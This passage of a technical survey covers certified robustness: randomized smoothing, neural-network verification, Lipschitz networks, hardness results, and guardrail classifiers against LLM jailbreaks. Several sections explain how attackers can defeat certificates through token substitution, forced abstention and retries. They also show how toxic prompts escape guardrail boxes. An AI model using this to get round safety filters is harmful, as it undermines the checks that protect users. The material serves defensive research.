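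They also smoothed a CIFAR-10 network that had not trained on noisy images. At σ = 0.5, its accuracy fell to zero for more than three quarters of the classes but was 98% for one class. This suggests that the network assigned almost every noisy image to that class. If it were the forbidden class, smoothing would make the problem much worse.

Training on noisy images reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. For networks that Mohapatra and colleagues trained and smoothed at σ = 0.12, accuracy was 67% for cats and 92% for cars. At σ = 1, it was 22% for cats and 68% for ships, the best class. A developer should therefore check the accuracy of each permitted class separately, since the average can hide a class that the smoothed network rarely classifies correctly.

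The certificate applies only to the smoothed system, so the developer has to deploy the averaging as well as the model. Producing an answer takes fewer noisy copies than certifying one. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' system took 0.15 seconds per answer on ImageNet and abstained on 12% of images because no answer was far enough ahead. Using 10,000 copies reduced abstentions to 1%. An attacker can make the system abstain more often by moving an image towards a point where two answers are almost equally common. Abstaining does not release the forbidden output, but it makes the system less useful. Because the system relies on sampling, each query also has up to a one-in-a-thousand chance of returning an answer other than the true most common one, and an attacker can try again.

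### The cap from sampling

The certified radius approaches infinity as q approaches zero, but no finite sample can show that q is zero. If all n copies are free of the forbidden output, the largest radius that the developer can certify is

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, q could still be as high as 0.00007, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. The certified radius can't exceed this even if the model never produces the forbidden output on any input. If 100 of the 100,000 copies elicit the output, the upper limit on q rises to about 0.00135, and the radius falls only to 3σ.

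Raising the cap by taking more copies soon becomes impractical. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 noisy copies, all classified the same way, while 5σ takes 24 million and 6σ takes 7 billion. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 copies. At the same speed, 5σ would take more than seven hours and 6σ about three months. Faster hardware would shorten these times but would not reduce the number of copies needed.

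Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, review attempts to reduce the computation that smoothing requires and conclude that most improvements to smoothing add computation. Pruning the network or storing its weights less precisely can speed up each run, but it changes the model, so a certificate for the original may not apply.

The easier way to get a larger radius is to increase σ, but this lowers accuracy. Cohen and colleagues measured *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the system classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. On ImageNet, the best σ for a radius of 0.5 was 0.25, which gave a certified accuracy of 49% and an ordinary accuracy of 67%. For a radius of 3, the best σ was 1, and certified accuracy fell to 12% and ordinary accuracy to 44%.

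Beyond some point, adding more noise reduces even the average radius. In Mohapatra and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the average radius for correctly classified images rose from 0.34 at σ = 0.12 to 1.80 at σ = 3. But when they counted misclassified images as having a radius of zero, the average peaked at 0.51 at σ = 0.5 and then fell to 0.32.

### How dimension enters

The formula for the certified radius does not include the input dimension d, but a fixed L2 distance allows less change to each value as d grows. Suppose σ is 0.5 and none of the 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet photograph elicits the forbidden output, so the radius is 1.9. The photograph has 150,528 values, and changing them all by the same amount moves it √150,528, or about 388, times that amount. The certificate therefore covers a change to every value of up to 1.9/388, or about 1.25/255, which is little more than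 one step on the 256-level scale.

The same radius on a CIFAR-10 image covers about 8.7/255, slightly more than the usual limit of 8/255. Covering 8/255 on the ImageNet photograph would take a radius of 12.2. Even if the classifier gave all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, σ would have to be about 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white, and a classifier could hardly recognize anything under that much noise.

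A simple example shows why it is difficult to find a type of noise better suited to L-infinity distance. Suppose the model gives the forbidden output whenever the sum of all d input values exceeds some cutoff. Independent noise with standard deviation σ changes the sum by about σ√d. An attacker who raises every value by a changes the sum by ad, which is a√d/σ standard deviations. To keep this number fixed as d grows, a must shrink in proportion to 1/√d. For large d, the shape of the noise barely matters, because the sum of many independent draws is close to normal.

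*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) proves a general version of this limit for a large class of independent noise distributions. It uses the Lp distance, which raises each difference to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. L-infinity is the limit as p grows. For p above 2, the largest radius that smoothing can certify shrinks with the dimension d at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p). The exponent is zero at p = 2, so the bound implies no shrinkage for L2 distance. For L-infinity the exponent is one half, which gives the 1/√d in the example.

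Making the noise in one value depend on the noise in others does not avoid the problem. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) study noise distributions that protect every possible model up to an L-infinity distance ε. They prove that, for a given gap between the two most common answers, the standard deviation of the noise must grow at least in proportion to ε√d in 99% of the values. As d increases, the noise must eventually obscure the image.

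Another result appears to show that L2 certificates also get worse with dimension. Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, limit the L2 radius for any continuous noise distribution that is symmetric about zero. As Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, restate it, the radius is below

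(5/√d) × L.

L is defined so that a fraction p/(1 − 5 × 10⁻⁷) of the noise has length at most L, where p is the probability of the most common answer. Dividing by 1 − 5 × 10⁻⁷ allows for error in estimating p.

The length of Gaussian noise is close to σ√d, so L is too, which cancels the factor 1/√d and makes the bound about 5σ for any d. This is not far above the 3.8σ that a developer can certify with 100,000 samples. The L2 radius falls with dimension only if the developer also reduces σ, for example to keep the total length of the noise fixed. Converting the radius to a change in every value divides it by √d again, and nothing cancels this second factor, so the limit is about 5σ/√d.

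Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can tolerate more noise. In the earlier example, where each pixel becomes a b by b block of identical pixels, a classifier can average each block and so tolerate a σ b times as large. The certified radius then also grows by a factor of b, so the permitted change per value stays constant. The loss therefore depends on whether the extra pixels are redundant and help to cancel the noise, or contain fine detail that the classifier needs and the noise obscures.

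### Two attempts to certify more

All these limits apply to methods that use only the frequency of each answer under one noise distribution. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) also counts answers under a second distribution, such as the same noise with its largest samples excluded. If the model satisfies a condition called *concentration*, the certifiable L2 radius grows in proportion to √d, so the permitted change per value no longer shrinks as images get larger.

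Concentration requires the model to give the same answer on almost all of the shorter noise draws, such as the shortest half. A developer who relies on it must assume that the forbidden output is absent from nearly all of a very large ball around the input. Sampling can only partly support this assumption, since 100,000 draws without the forbidden output are still consistent with a failure rate of about 7 in 100,000. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* reports that such sampling error quickly suppresses the √d growth. The method still certifies more than the standard one, and the advantage increases with the number of samples.

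*Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024) derives a bound using other noise distributions and shows that it is essentially equivalent to the √d bound, although it appears to grow faster. The new bound's proof also depends on a concentration assumption.

Xia and colleagues reduce the dimension instead. Their dual smoothing takes alternate pixels to split an image into two smaller ones, adds noise to each, and runs a separate classifier on each. The system adds the two classifiers' probabilities and returns the class with the highest total. If the leading class has probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, the certified radius is

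(σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

When both probabilities equal p, this radius is √2 times the ordinary radius, σΦ⁻¹(p). It is larger because the attacker must split the change between two classifiers.

Xia and colleagues say dual smoothing eases the curse of dimensionality. But their comparison of the theoretical limits sets σ to 1/√d, which by itself makes the radius for ordinary smoothing shrink as images grow. With σ fixed, neither limit depends on d, and dual smoothing raises the limit by a factor of only about 1.4.

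Even this gain requires each classifier to be as confident with half the pixels as a single classifier is with all of them. This holds if neighbouring pixels are identical, but a single classifier could then average each pair and tolerate √2 times as much noise, which gives the same radius. Xia and colleagues nevertheless report substantial improvements in accuracy and certified radius on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the split seems to help real networks in ways this simple comparison leaves out.

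### Deleting and masking words

Gaussian noise can't be added to tokens, so smoothing for text hides or deletes some of them at random. The earlier model gives the forbidden output whenever a particular trigger token appears in the prompt. If each noisy copy of the prompt keeps a random 10% of the tokens, a single trigger remains in only 10% of copies, and the majority vote suppresses the output. With six triggers in the prompt, about 47% of copies contain at least one, but with seven the share rises to 52% and the majority vote returns the forbidden output.

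This example is also the worst case. Suppose a prompt has N tokens, each copy keeps k of them, and an attacker substitutes r. The probability that a copy contains none of the substituted tokens is

ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. For long prompts, this is close to (1 − k/N)^r. Copies without substituted tokens look exactly as they did before the attack, so the probability of the forbidden output rises by at most 1 − ρ. A majority vote is safe if q + 1 − ρ is below one half. Even when q is zero, ρ has to exceed one half, so a system that keeps half or more of the tokens can't certify against a single substitution.

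This limit casts doubt on the impressive figures that Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. They train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to recognize harmful requests from incomplete text, then hide tokens from it by blocking attention to them. They report that, with 70% of the tokens kept, a standard automated attack succeeds 1.2% of the time, down from 84.2% for the undefended model, and the average certified radius is 14.6 tokens.

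The attack result is a measurement and may well be right for the attacks tested, but the radius does not follow from the proof. The theorem requires the gap between the probabilities of refusal and compliance to exceed 1 − 2ρ, whereas the proof shows that it must exceed 2(1 − ρ). Suppose a model always refuses unless it sees one particular token. It refuses every copy of the original request, so the gap is 1. If an attacker replaces another token with that one, the new token appears in 70% of the copies, so the majority verdict is compliance. The theorem as stated requires a gap of only 0.4 and would certify the request against this attack.

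The table compares the median radius they report with the largest radius their proof's condition allows. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, to test how much ability the model retains.

| Tokens kept | MMLU accuracy | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.2% | 28 | 6 |
| 20% | 48.6% | 24 | 3 |
| 30% | 56.1% | 21 | 1 |
| 50% | 65.8% | 15 | 0 |
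| 70% | 67.9% | 8 | 0 |

Even the theorem's condition could not support an average of 14.6 substitutions at 70%. It would allow at most seven, because the 100,000 samples used are too few to show that the gap is close enough to 1 for a higher limit.

The guarantee also assumes that the attacker cannot change the system prompt or the fixed template around the user's message, which is reasonable if the operator controls them. The proof compares prompts of equal length, so it covers substitutions but not added text. It certifies the verdict, refusal or compliance. A majority vote over full replies would rarely be useful, since two sampled replies are seldom identical.

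*AdaptDel* deletes each word independently at random and certifies against insertions, deletions and substitutions together. This works because an original text and its edited version share a long sequence of words, and random deletions can reduce both to the same shorter text. The method deletes a larger share of longer texts, which usually contain more redundant words.

*AdaptDel* tested this on four classification tasks, with texts averaging between 134 and 270 words. The version that tunes the deletion rate to each range of text lengths certified an average of 0.8 words on five-way ratings of Yelp reviews, where accuracy fell from 69% to 56%. On the most favourable task, it certified about 12 words, and accuracy fell from 98% to 97%. Each certificate took 5,000 runs of the classifier and had up to a 5% chance of being wrong.

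These tasks suit deletion because clues to the topic or tone of a text are often spread throughout it. But a harmful request may depend on two words, such as "tax fraud". If the system deletes 90% of the words, both remain in only 1% of copies, and the classifier must judge the other copies from harmless fragments. A certificate that covers a 20-word suffix requires keeping at most about 3.4% of the words, which leaves three or four words of a 100-word prompt.

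*CluCERT* tries to preserve the meaning of the noisy copies. It first uses a language model to shorten the input to its most informative words, then hides some of those words and fills the gaps with synonyms. It groups the resulting sentences by meaning and counts votes only from the largest group. With 1,000 copies per input and ChatGPT-3.5 as the classifier, the average certified radius was 1.6 words for film-review sentiment, 3.5 for news topics and 1.2 for school mathematics problems.

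Those radii depend on several assumptions. The theorem multiplies the attacker's possible influence by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which represents how stable the answers are after the gaps are filled. Without evidence about the model, only γ = 1 is safe. The proof also requires the filled-in words to depend only on the words still visible, but a synonym depends on the hidden word, so an attacker's substitution can affect a copy even when the system hides the substituted word. Finally, the radius counts changes to the shortened text, and changing one word of the original could lead the language model to select different words, which might count as several changes.

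A safety filter can make use of smoothing's ability to certify that an output is present. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, certify that a filter will continue to label an input "unsafe" after an attacker alters it. The filter raises an alarm when the share of noisy copies it considers unsafe exceeds a threshold τ, which can be well below one half. For an image, if the original share is p, the radius is

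σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, lowering the threshold τ from 0.5 to 0.1 doubles the radius from 0.64 to 1.28. The same change helps with text. If every copy of a prompt is labelled unsafe, a filter that keeps half of the tokens can withstand three substitutions instead of none. However, the lower threshold causes more false alarms, since the filter now blocks any harmless input for which more than 10% of the copies look unsafe.

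Delattre and colleagues designed their method for inputs that combine text and an image, where each may be harmless alone but harmful together. Certifying the two parts separately is not enough, because an attacker can change both at once. Suppose the filter classifies 90% of an input's noisy copies as unsafe and raises an alarm above 50%. A permitted change to the text might reduce the share to 60%, and a permitted change to the image might reduce it to 51%, so either change alone leaves the alarm on. Together they could reduce it to 16%. The method therefore calculates the worst combination of changes directly. Delattre and colleagues also tested an earlier approach, which keeps random parts of the text and image independently, on memes whose text and image are harmful only together. It certified none of them, because the noisy copies too rarely preserved the harmful combination.

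## Proving absence over a whole region of inputs

A smoothing certificate covers a ball around one input. Ruling out the forbidden output for every possible image this way would require certifying enough images for their balls to cover the whole input space, which is far too many in high dimensions.

A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a cube with 3,072 dimensions and sides of length 1, so the cube has a volume of 1. For even D, a ball of radius r in D dimensions has the volume

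π^(D/2) × r^D / (D/2)!

With D = 3,072 and r = 0.5, π^1536 is about 10⁷⁶⁴, 0.5^3072 is about 10⁻⁹²⁵ and the factorial of 1,536 is about 10⁴²²⁹, so each ball's volume is about 10⁻⁴³⁹⁰. Covering the cube would take at least 10⁴³⁹⁰ balls, even if they never overlapped or extended outside it.

Even at a radius of 1.9, the largest that smoothing can certify with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, covering the cube takes at least about 10²⁶⁰⁹ balls. A single ball would need a radius of 13.4 to match the cube's volume. The usual L-infinity limit of 8/255 gives small boxes instead of balls, and covering the cube takes about 10³⁶⁹⁹ of them.

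For a cube with 20 dimensions, the same formula gives about 40 million balls of radius 0.5. Covering might be feasible if all inputs stayed in a set with the low effective dimension estimated for natural images, but an attacker has no reason to stay in that set. A proof for a large region has to handle all its inputs at once.

### Passing a region through the network

To prove absence over a whole region, *bound propagation* computes limits on what each part of the network can output when the input is anywhere in that region. For example, a network might have two neurons and one input x between −1 and 1. Each neuron is a *ReLU*, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The first computes a = max(0, x) and the second b = max(0, −x). The network produces the forbidden output when a + b is above 1.5.

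1. If x is between −1 and 1, then a is between 0 and 1, and so is b.
2. Adding these intervals puts a + b between 0 and 2. The upper limit is above 1.5, so this proves nothing.
3. Split the input interval at 0. If x is between −1 and 0, then a is 0 and b is at most 1, so the sum is at most 1.
4. If x is between 0 and 1, then b is 0 and a is at most 1, so the sum is again at most 1.
5. Both halves stay below 1.5, so no input in the region elicits the forbidden output.

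The first attempt failed because it allowed a and b to both equal 1, which can't happen for any single x. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that such methods can make "stupid mistakes" when the limits are too coarse, but says they work well in practice. These mistakes can prevent a proof, but they can't produce a false one.

*Branch-and-bound* automates the procedure. It computes limits for a region, splits the region if they are too loose, and repeats this for each part. Meanwhile, it searches for an input that elicits the output. The process ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

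The best current verifiers use straight lines as limits instead of fixed numbers. For x between −1 and 1, max(0, x) is at most (1 + x)/2 and max(0, −x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these limits, x cancels, leaving an exact upper limit of 1 without a split. In a deep network, however, the lines fit less closely with each layer, so the verifier still has to split.

A verifier can split either the inputs or the neurons. Halving the range of each input once divides a CIFAR-10 region into 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, smaller ones, so splitting inputs is practical only for networks with few inputs. For images, verifiers usually split a neuron into two cases, one where its incoming value is positive and one where it is negative. The neuron is linear in each case, so it adds no error. If n neurons remain undecided, there can be up to 2ⁿ cases, though good limits often eliminate most of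 them early.

### What current verifiers can handle

Verifiers compete each year on a shared set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 of them, and the table shows a selection. A verifier solves a problem if it proves the property or finds a valid counterexample before time runs out.

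| Networks | Inputs | Parameters | Region | Most problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state within fixed limits | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | Parts of the state space | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Around one image | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | Within 1/255 of one image | 123 of 200, or 200 (see below) |
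| VGG-16 image classifier | 150,528 | 138 million | Around one image | 18 of 18 |

The number of inputs and the size of the region matter more than the number of parameters. Another set of problems uses specially structured networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and each problem covers a whole square of input values. Several verifiers solved all 32 problems. Each proof for the image classifiers covers changes to a single image, so the covering count applies to these proofs as it does to smoothing.

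The figure for vision transformers is uncertain. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the next best reported 123. The organisers of that test removed nearly all cases with known counterexamples, so wrongly reported proofs would go undetected, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other tests. The organisers also removed cases that a simple method could prove, so 123 of 200 understates how often verifiers succeed on such networks.

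Those transformers have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. An 8-billion-parameter language model is about 100,000 times as large.

Proofs are easier if the developer trains the network with verification in mind, but this makes the network less accurate. One CIFAR-10 network in the competition, trained to resist changes of up to 2/255, classifies 84% of test images correctly, and a leading verifier proved 66% both correct and safe from such changes. For a similar network trained for 8/255, the figures are 57% and 35%. Across six networks of this kind, 5% of 60,000 attempted proofs were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

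These proofs rule out every wrong class, so proofs against a single forbidden class should succeed for more images. But no verifier could prove that an ordinary classifier never outputs a given class over the whole cube, because the searches described earlier found images that elicit each CIFAR-10 class.

A verifier may have bugs. In the competition's main track, one well-placed verifier gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its numbers, which can matter when a score is extremely close to the threshold. Ladner and colleagues have a long-term goal of requiring verifiers to produce proofs for their claims of absence.

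### Networks whose scores change slowly

A developer can avoid much of this computation by building a network whose scores cannot change quickly as the input changes. The *Lipschitz constant* L of a score is the most the score can change per unit of change in the input. Suppose the forbidden output's score is m below its threshold at some input. Moving the input by a distance r raises the score by at most Lr, so the output stays absent at every distance below m/L. Computing this certificate takes one run of the network.

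The same reasoning applies to inputs that do elicit the output. If the score is m above the threshold, every input within m/L also elicits the output. Inside a slab of thickness t, the score can therefore exceed the threshold by at most Lt/2. For the slabs described earlier, a billionth of a unit thick, that is at most half a billionth when L is 1. If the system produces the forbidden output only when its score exceeds the threshold by 0.01, inputs in these slabs no longer elicit it.

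The remaining sets of inputs that elicit the output can still be too small for random testing to find. For instance, a ball of radius 0.5 has the tiny volume calculated above.

A Lipschitz certificate could in principle cover the entire cube. For CIFAR-10-sized images, the corners are √3072/2, or about 27.7, from the centre. With L = 1, one certificate at the centre covers every possible image if the forbidden score there is at least 27.7 below its threshold. At ImageNet size, the required margin is 194. Two CIFAR-10-sized images of random noise are about 22.6 apart, so their scores can differ by at most that much. The score would therefore have to vary so little, relative to its margin, that replacing one noise image with another could not use up the margin.

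A developer can always create this margin by subtracting a large constant from the forbidden class's score. This effectively deletes the class, which works for suppressing a label but not for suppressing an output made of the same words as permitted outputs.

To use these certificates, the developer needs an upper bound on L. Multiplying the bounds for the individual layers gives a valid bound, but it can be far above the true value. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together the layers leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Ten layers alternating in this way would give a bound of 1,024, while the true constant would still be 1.

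Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds an image classifier almost entirely from such operations. The classifier mixes information between neighbouring positions by shifting some of the numbers sideways, and it takes absolute values where most networks use ReLUs. It does not use attention, because an attention layer's Lipschitz constant is hard to limit.

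Training had been the main obstacle because an ordinary training step destroys orthogonality. LipNeXt keeps each matrix orthogonal by multiplying it by a small rotation at every step. Computing the rotation exactly takes a lot of computation, but a short series approximates it well when the steps are small, and the training program corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the data. This made it practical to train networks with up to 2 billion parameters.

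| Images | Parameters | L2 radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best earlier Lipschitz result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with extra synthetic images | 512 million | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with extra synthetic images | 512 million | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% | 54.5% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet, trained for the larger radius | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 14.2% |

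The radii are small. Changing every value in an ImageNet photograph by one step on the 256-step scale is enough to take it outside a radius of 1. Judging by the 2019 results given earlier, smoothing probably certifies more photographs at these distances. But the Lipschitz certificate needs no noisy copies and carries no risk of sampling error.

Making LipNeXt four times as wide raised its certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% on a 400-class subset of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, however, Hu and colleagues found that certified accuracy fell as the network grew, until they added synthetic training images.

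A theorem gives one reason why smooth networks might need many parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider n training examples with D input dimensions and partly random labels. They prove that if a network with p parameters fits the labels more closely than the underlying pattern allows, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of the order of

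√(nD/p).

This ignores logarithmic factors and assumes inputs scaled to a length of about 1. Roughly n parameters can be enough to fit n examples, but fitting them smoothly takes about nD. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The inputs satisfy an isoperimetric inequality, so a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L rarely strays from its average by much more than L/√D.
2. To match the random part of the labels, the function has to stray in the right direction on many examples at once. The chance of this is around exp(−nD/L²).
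3. A network with p adjustable parameters can represent about exp(p) noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to match the labels only if p is at least about nD/L².

For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, nD is about 154 million. For ImageNet's 1.28 million, it is about 190 billion, nearly a hundred times the size of the largest LipNeXt network. But if the relevant dimension is the participation ratio of about 20 measured for natural images, the ImageNet figure drops to about 26 million. The first step is also doubtful for photographs, since the half-space experiments described earlier suggest that real images concentrate much less than the theory assumes. The law supports the general idea that smoothness requires more parameters, but a developer can't use it to calculate how many.

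LipNeXt's results are consistent with that idea, though they don't test the law directly. Its Lipschitz constant is fixed at 1, so extra parameters improve its fit to the data. In the widening experiment, ordinary accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7%.

### Why no verifier is fast on every network

Branch-and-bound can take exponential time, and complexity theory suggests that every method will on some networks. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, give a hardness proof for networks with one hidden layer and a single output number. Their proof starts from a set of points joined by lines, each with a positive or negative weight. It is NP-complete to decide whether the points can be divided into two groups so that the weights of the lines between the groups add up to more than zero.

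To turn it into a verification problem, give each point i an input xᵢ. The two neurons in the earlier example added up to |x|, so two neurons per line can compute |xᵢ − xⱼ|. Multiply each of these by the weight wᵢⱼ of the line and add them up:

φ(x) = Σ wᵢⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

- If some division of the points has a positive total, set the inputs in one group to 1 and in the other to 0. The output φ(x) then equals that total.
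- Now suppose that φ(x) is positive for some x. Any cutoff between the lowest and highest input divides the points into those above and those below. The difference |xᵢ − xⱼ| is the length of the range of cutoffs that separate i from j, so φ(x) adds up the totals for all the cutoffs. At least one of those totals must be positive.
- Halving every input halves the output. If φ is positive anywhere, it is therefore positive at inputs as close to zero as one likes.

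Proving that φ never exceeds zero therefore proves that the puzzle has no solution, and no algorithm can always settle this in polynomial time unless P = NP. Because of the last step, shrinking the region does not remove the worst case. In practice, though, trained networks are much easier to verify over small regions, because most neurons stay on one side of zero throughout the region.

Worst-case hardness also implies little about small problems. One test in the 2026 competition encodes logic puzzles with up to 100 variables as ReLU networks, and four verifiers solved all 100 of its problems.

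Verification may be hard only when the input has many dimensions. A single hidden layer of n neurons divides a d-dimensional input space into at most about n^d regions, and the network is linear on each, so a program can check them one at a time. With 100 neurons, there are up to about 10¹⁰ regions in five dimensions and 10²⁰ in ten. An algorithm whose running time is a function of d times a fixed power of the network's size would be much better, because the power would not grow with d.

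*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that no such algorithm exists unless the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are equal, which most researchers doubt. It also proves that computing a ReLU network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, as is estimating it to within a constant factor when the network has two or more hidden layers. LipNeXt avoids this problem because its design guarantees that the Lipschitz constant is at most 1, so nobody has to compute the exact value.

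The same paper also says that checking all the regions is essentially the best possible method, so any algorithm must take time n^(cd) for some constant c above zero. This claim relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted in October 2026 by publishing a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-part clauses can be true. The hypothesis held that for some constant δ above zero, no algorithm solves every formula with n variables in about 2^(δn) steps. Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n).

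| Result about ReLU networks | Assumption | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time algorithm verifies every network, even with one hidden layer | P ≠ NP | Still supported |
| No polynomial-time algorithm computes every Lipschitz constant, or estimates it with two or more hidden layers | P ≠ NP | Still supported |
| No verification algorithm keeps the power of the network size fixed as inputs increase | FPT ≠ W[1] | Still supported |
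| Checking every linear region is essentially optimal | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Lost its support |
| Deciding whether a layer of m neurons ever gives two inputs the same output takes time exponential in m | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Lost its support |

The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that FPT and W[1] differ, so its refutation removes one argument for that assumption without disproving it. Researchers still build on the assumption. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) considers what lower bounds the assumption can supply in place of the hypothesis.

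A weaker version of the lost result may also survive. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes falling back on a 1990 hypothesis, which is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms are far too slow to contradict it. If the standard chain of reductions carries over, the hypothesis would still rule out verification in time n^√d, for example, but not a slight improvement on n^d.

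Nothing changes for developers yet, because losing a lower bound does not give them a faster verifier. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that the new algorithms help with other problems only if those problems can be translated into 3-SAT without adding too many variables. The algorithms are also impractical. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that methods of this type cannot beat existing ones on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

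### Regions inside a language model

For text, the developer also needs a region that corresponds to sentences with related meanings. One approach is to define it using the numbers that a model computes from the text, which tend to be close for sentences with similar meanings. A test in the 2026 competition does this for questions to a medical chatbot and for questions about whether a chatbot is human. Its designers wrote multiple rewordings of each sentence, used a language model to convert them into lists of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing those lists. The verifier then had to show that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Of 1,080 boxes, the best verifiers proved 418 safe and found counterexamples in the other 662.

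Kezins and colleagues applied this idea to *guardrail classifiers*, which block prompts that look harmful. They trained three, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each converts a prompt into a vector h, which has 4,096 numbers for Llama. A final step computes the score w·h + b and turns it into a probability of harm. The classifier blocks the prompt if this probability is above a threshold.

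They ran 10,000 known toxic prompts through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting vectors, after rotating the axes to make the box fit more tightly. If the box allows coordinate i to range from lᵢ to uᵢ, the lowest score anywhere in it is

b + Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ).

This is interval propagation through a single linear layer. It is exact here because each coordinate appears only once. If the lowest score is above the threshold, the classifier blocks every prompt whose vector lies in the box. The check takes only a few thousand multiplications.

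None of the classifiers passed, either with one box or with several smaller boxes around clusters of prompts. This was partly inevitable, because some of the toxic prompts used to build the boxes had probabilities of harm as low as 0.002 to 0.070, far below the thresholds, and a box that contains a missed prompt can't pass. Kezins and colleagues rightly take these prompts as evidence that the failures are real, but running the classifier on the 10,000 prompts would have revealed them.

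Removing the missed prompts might not be enough, because a box in thousands of dimensions has corners far from all the points it was drawn around. If the coordinates vary independently and equally, the box extends three standard deviations each way in every coordinate, and the classifier weights all 4,096 coordinates equally, then the lowest score in the box is 3 × √4096, or 192, standard deviations of the score below the average. Hardly any real prompt would score more than four below.

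Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with normal distributions fitted to the toxic prompts' vectors. They calculated that, at its best threshold, the classifier would block 90% of the distribution for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These percentages describe the fitted distributions, which may not match real prompts. The Llama classifier gave all 100 toxic test prompts a probability at or above its threshold. If it missed 20% of such prompts, the chance of catching all 100 would be about 2 in 10 billion, so the fitted distribution describes them poorly.

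Even a successful proof would cover only the final step, from vector to decision. It would not establish which prompts produce vectors inside the box. Kezins and colleagues tested this with toxic prompts they had not used to draw the box. For Llama, only 23% landed inside the single box, and using several boxes raised this to at most 28%. A certificate for the single box would therefore have left out more than three quarters of new toxic prompts, even though nobody had designed them to evade it. The prompts were all toxic speech, so the boxes give no assurance about other requests, such as those for help with tax fraud.

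To close this gap, a developer would have to prove that every harmful prompt produces a vector inside the certified region. That requires an exact definition of a harmful prompt and a proof about the billions of parameters that compute the vector. Enlarging the region until it holds every vector the model can produce would avoid both requirements, but the region would then include the vectors of all harmless prompts, so a classifier that passed the check would block every prompt.

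## What random testing and single-prompt verification can certify

Random testing can easily find a large set of eliciting inputs, although ruling one out by proof is hard. If a random input lands in the set with probability μ, a tester needs about 1/μ draws on average to find one, and 3/μ draws give a 95% chance of at least one hit. About 0.2% of random prompts trigger the earlier model that responds to one particular token, so a tester who knows nothing about that token would see the output after about 500 prompts on average.

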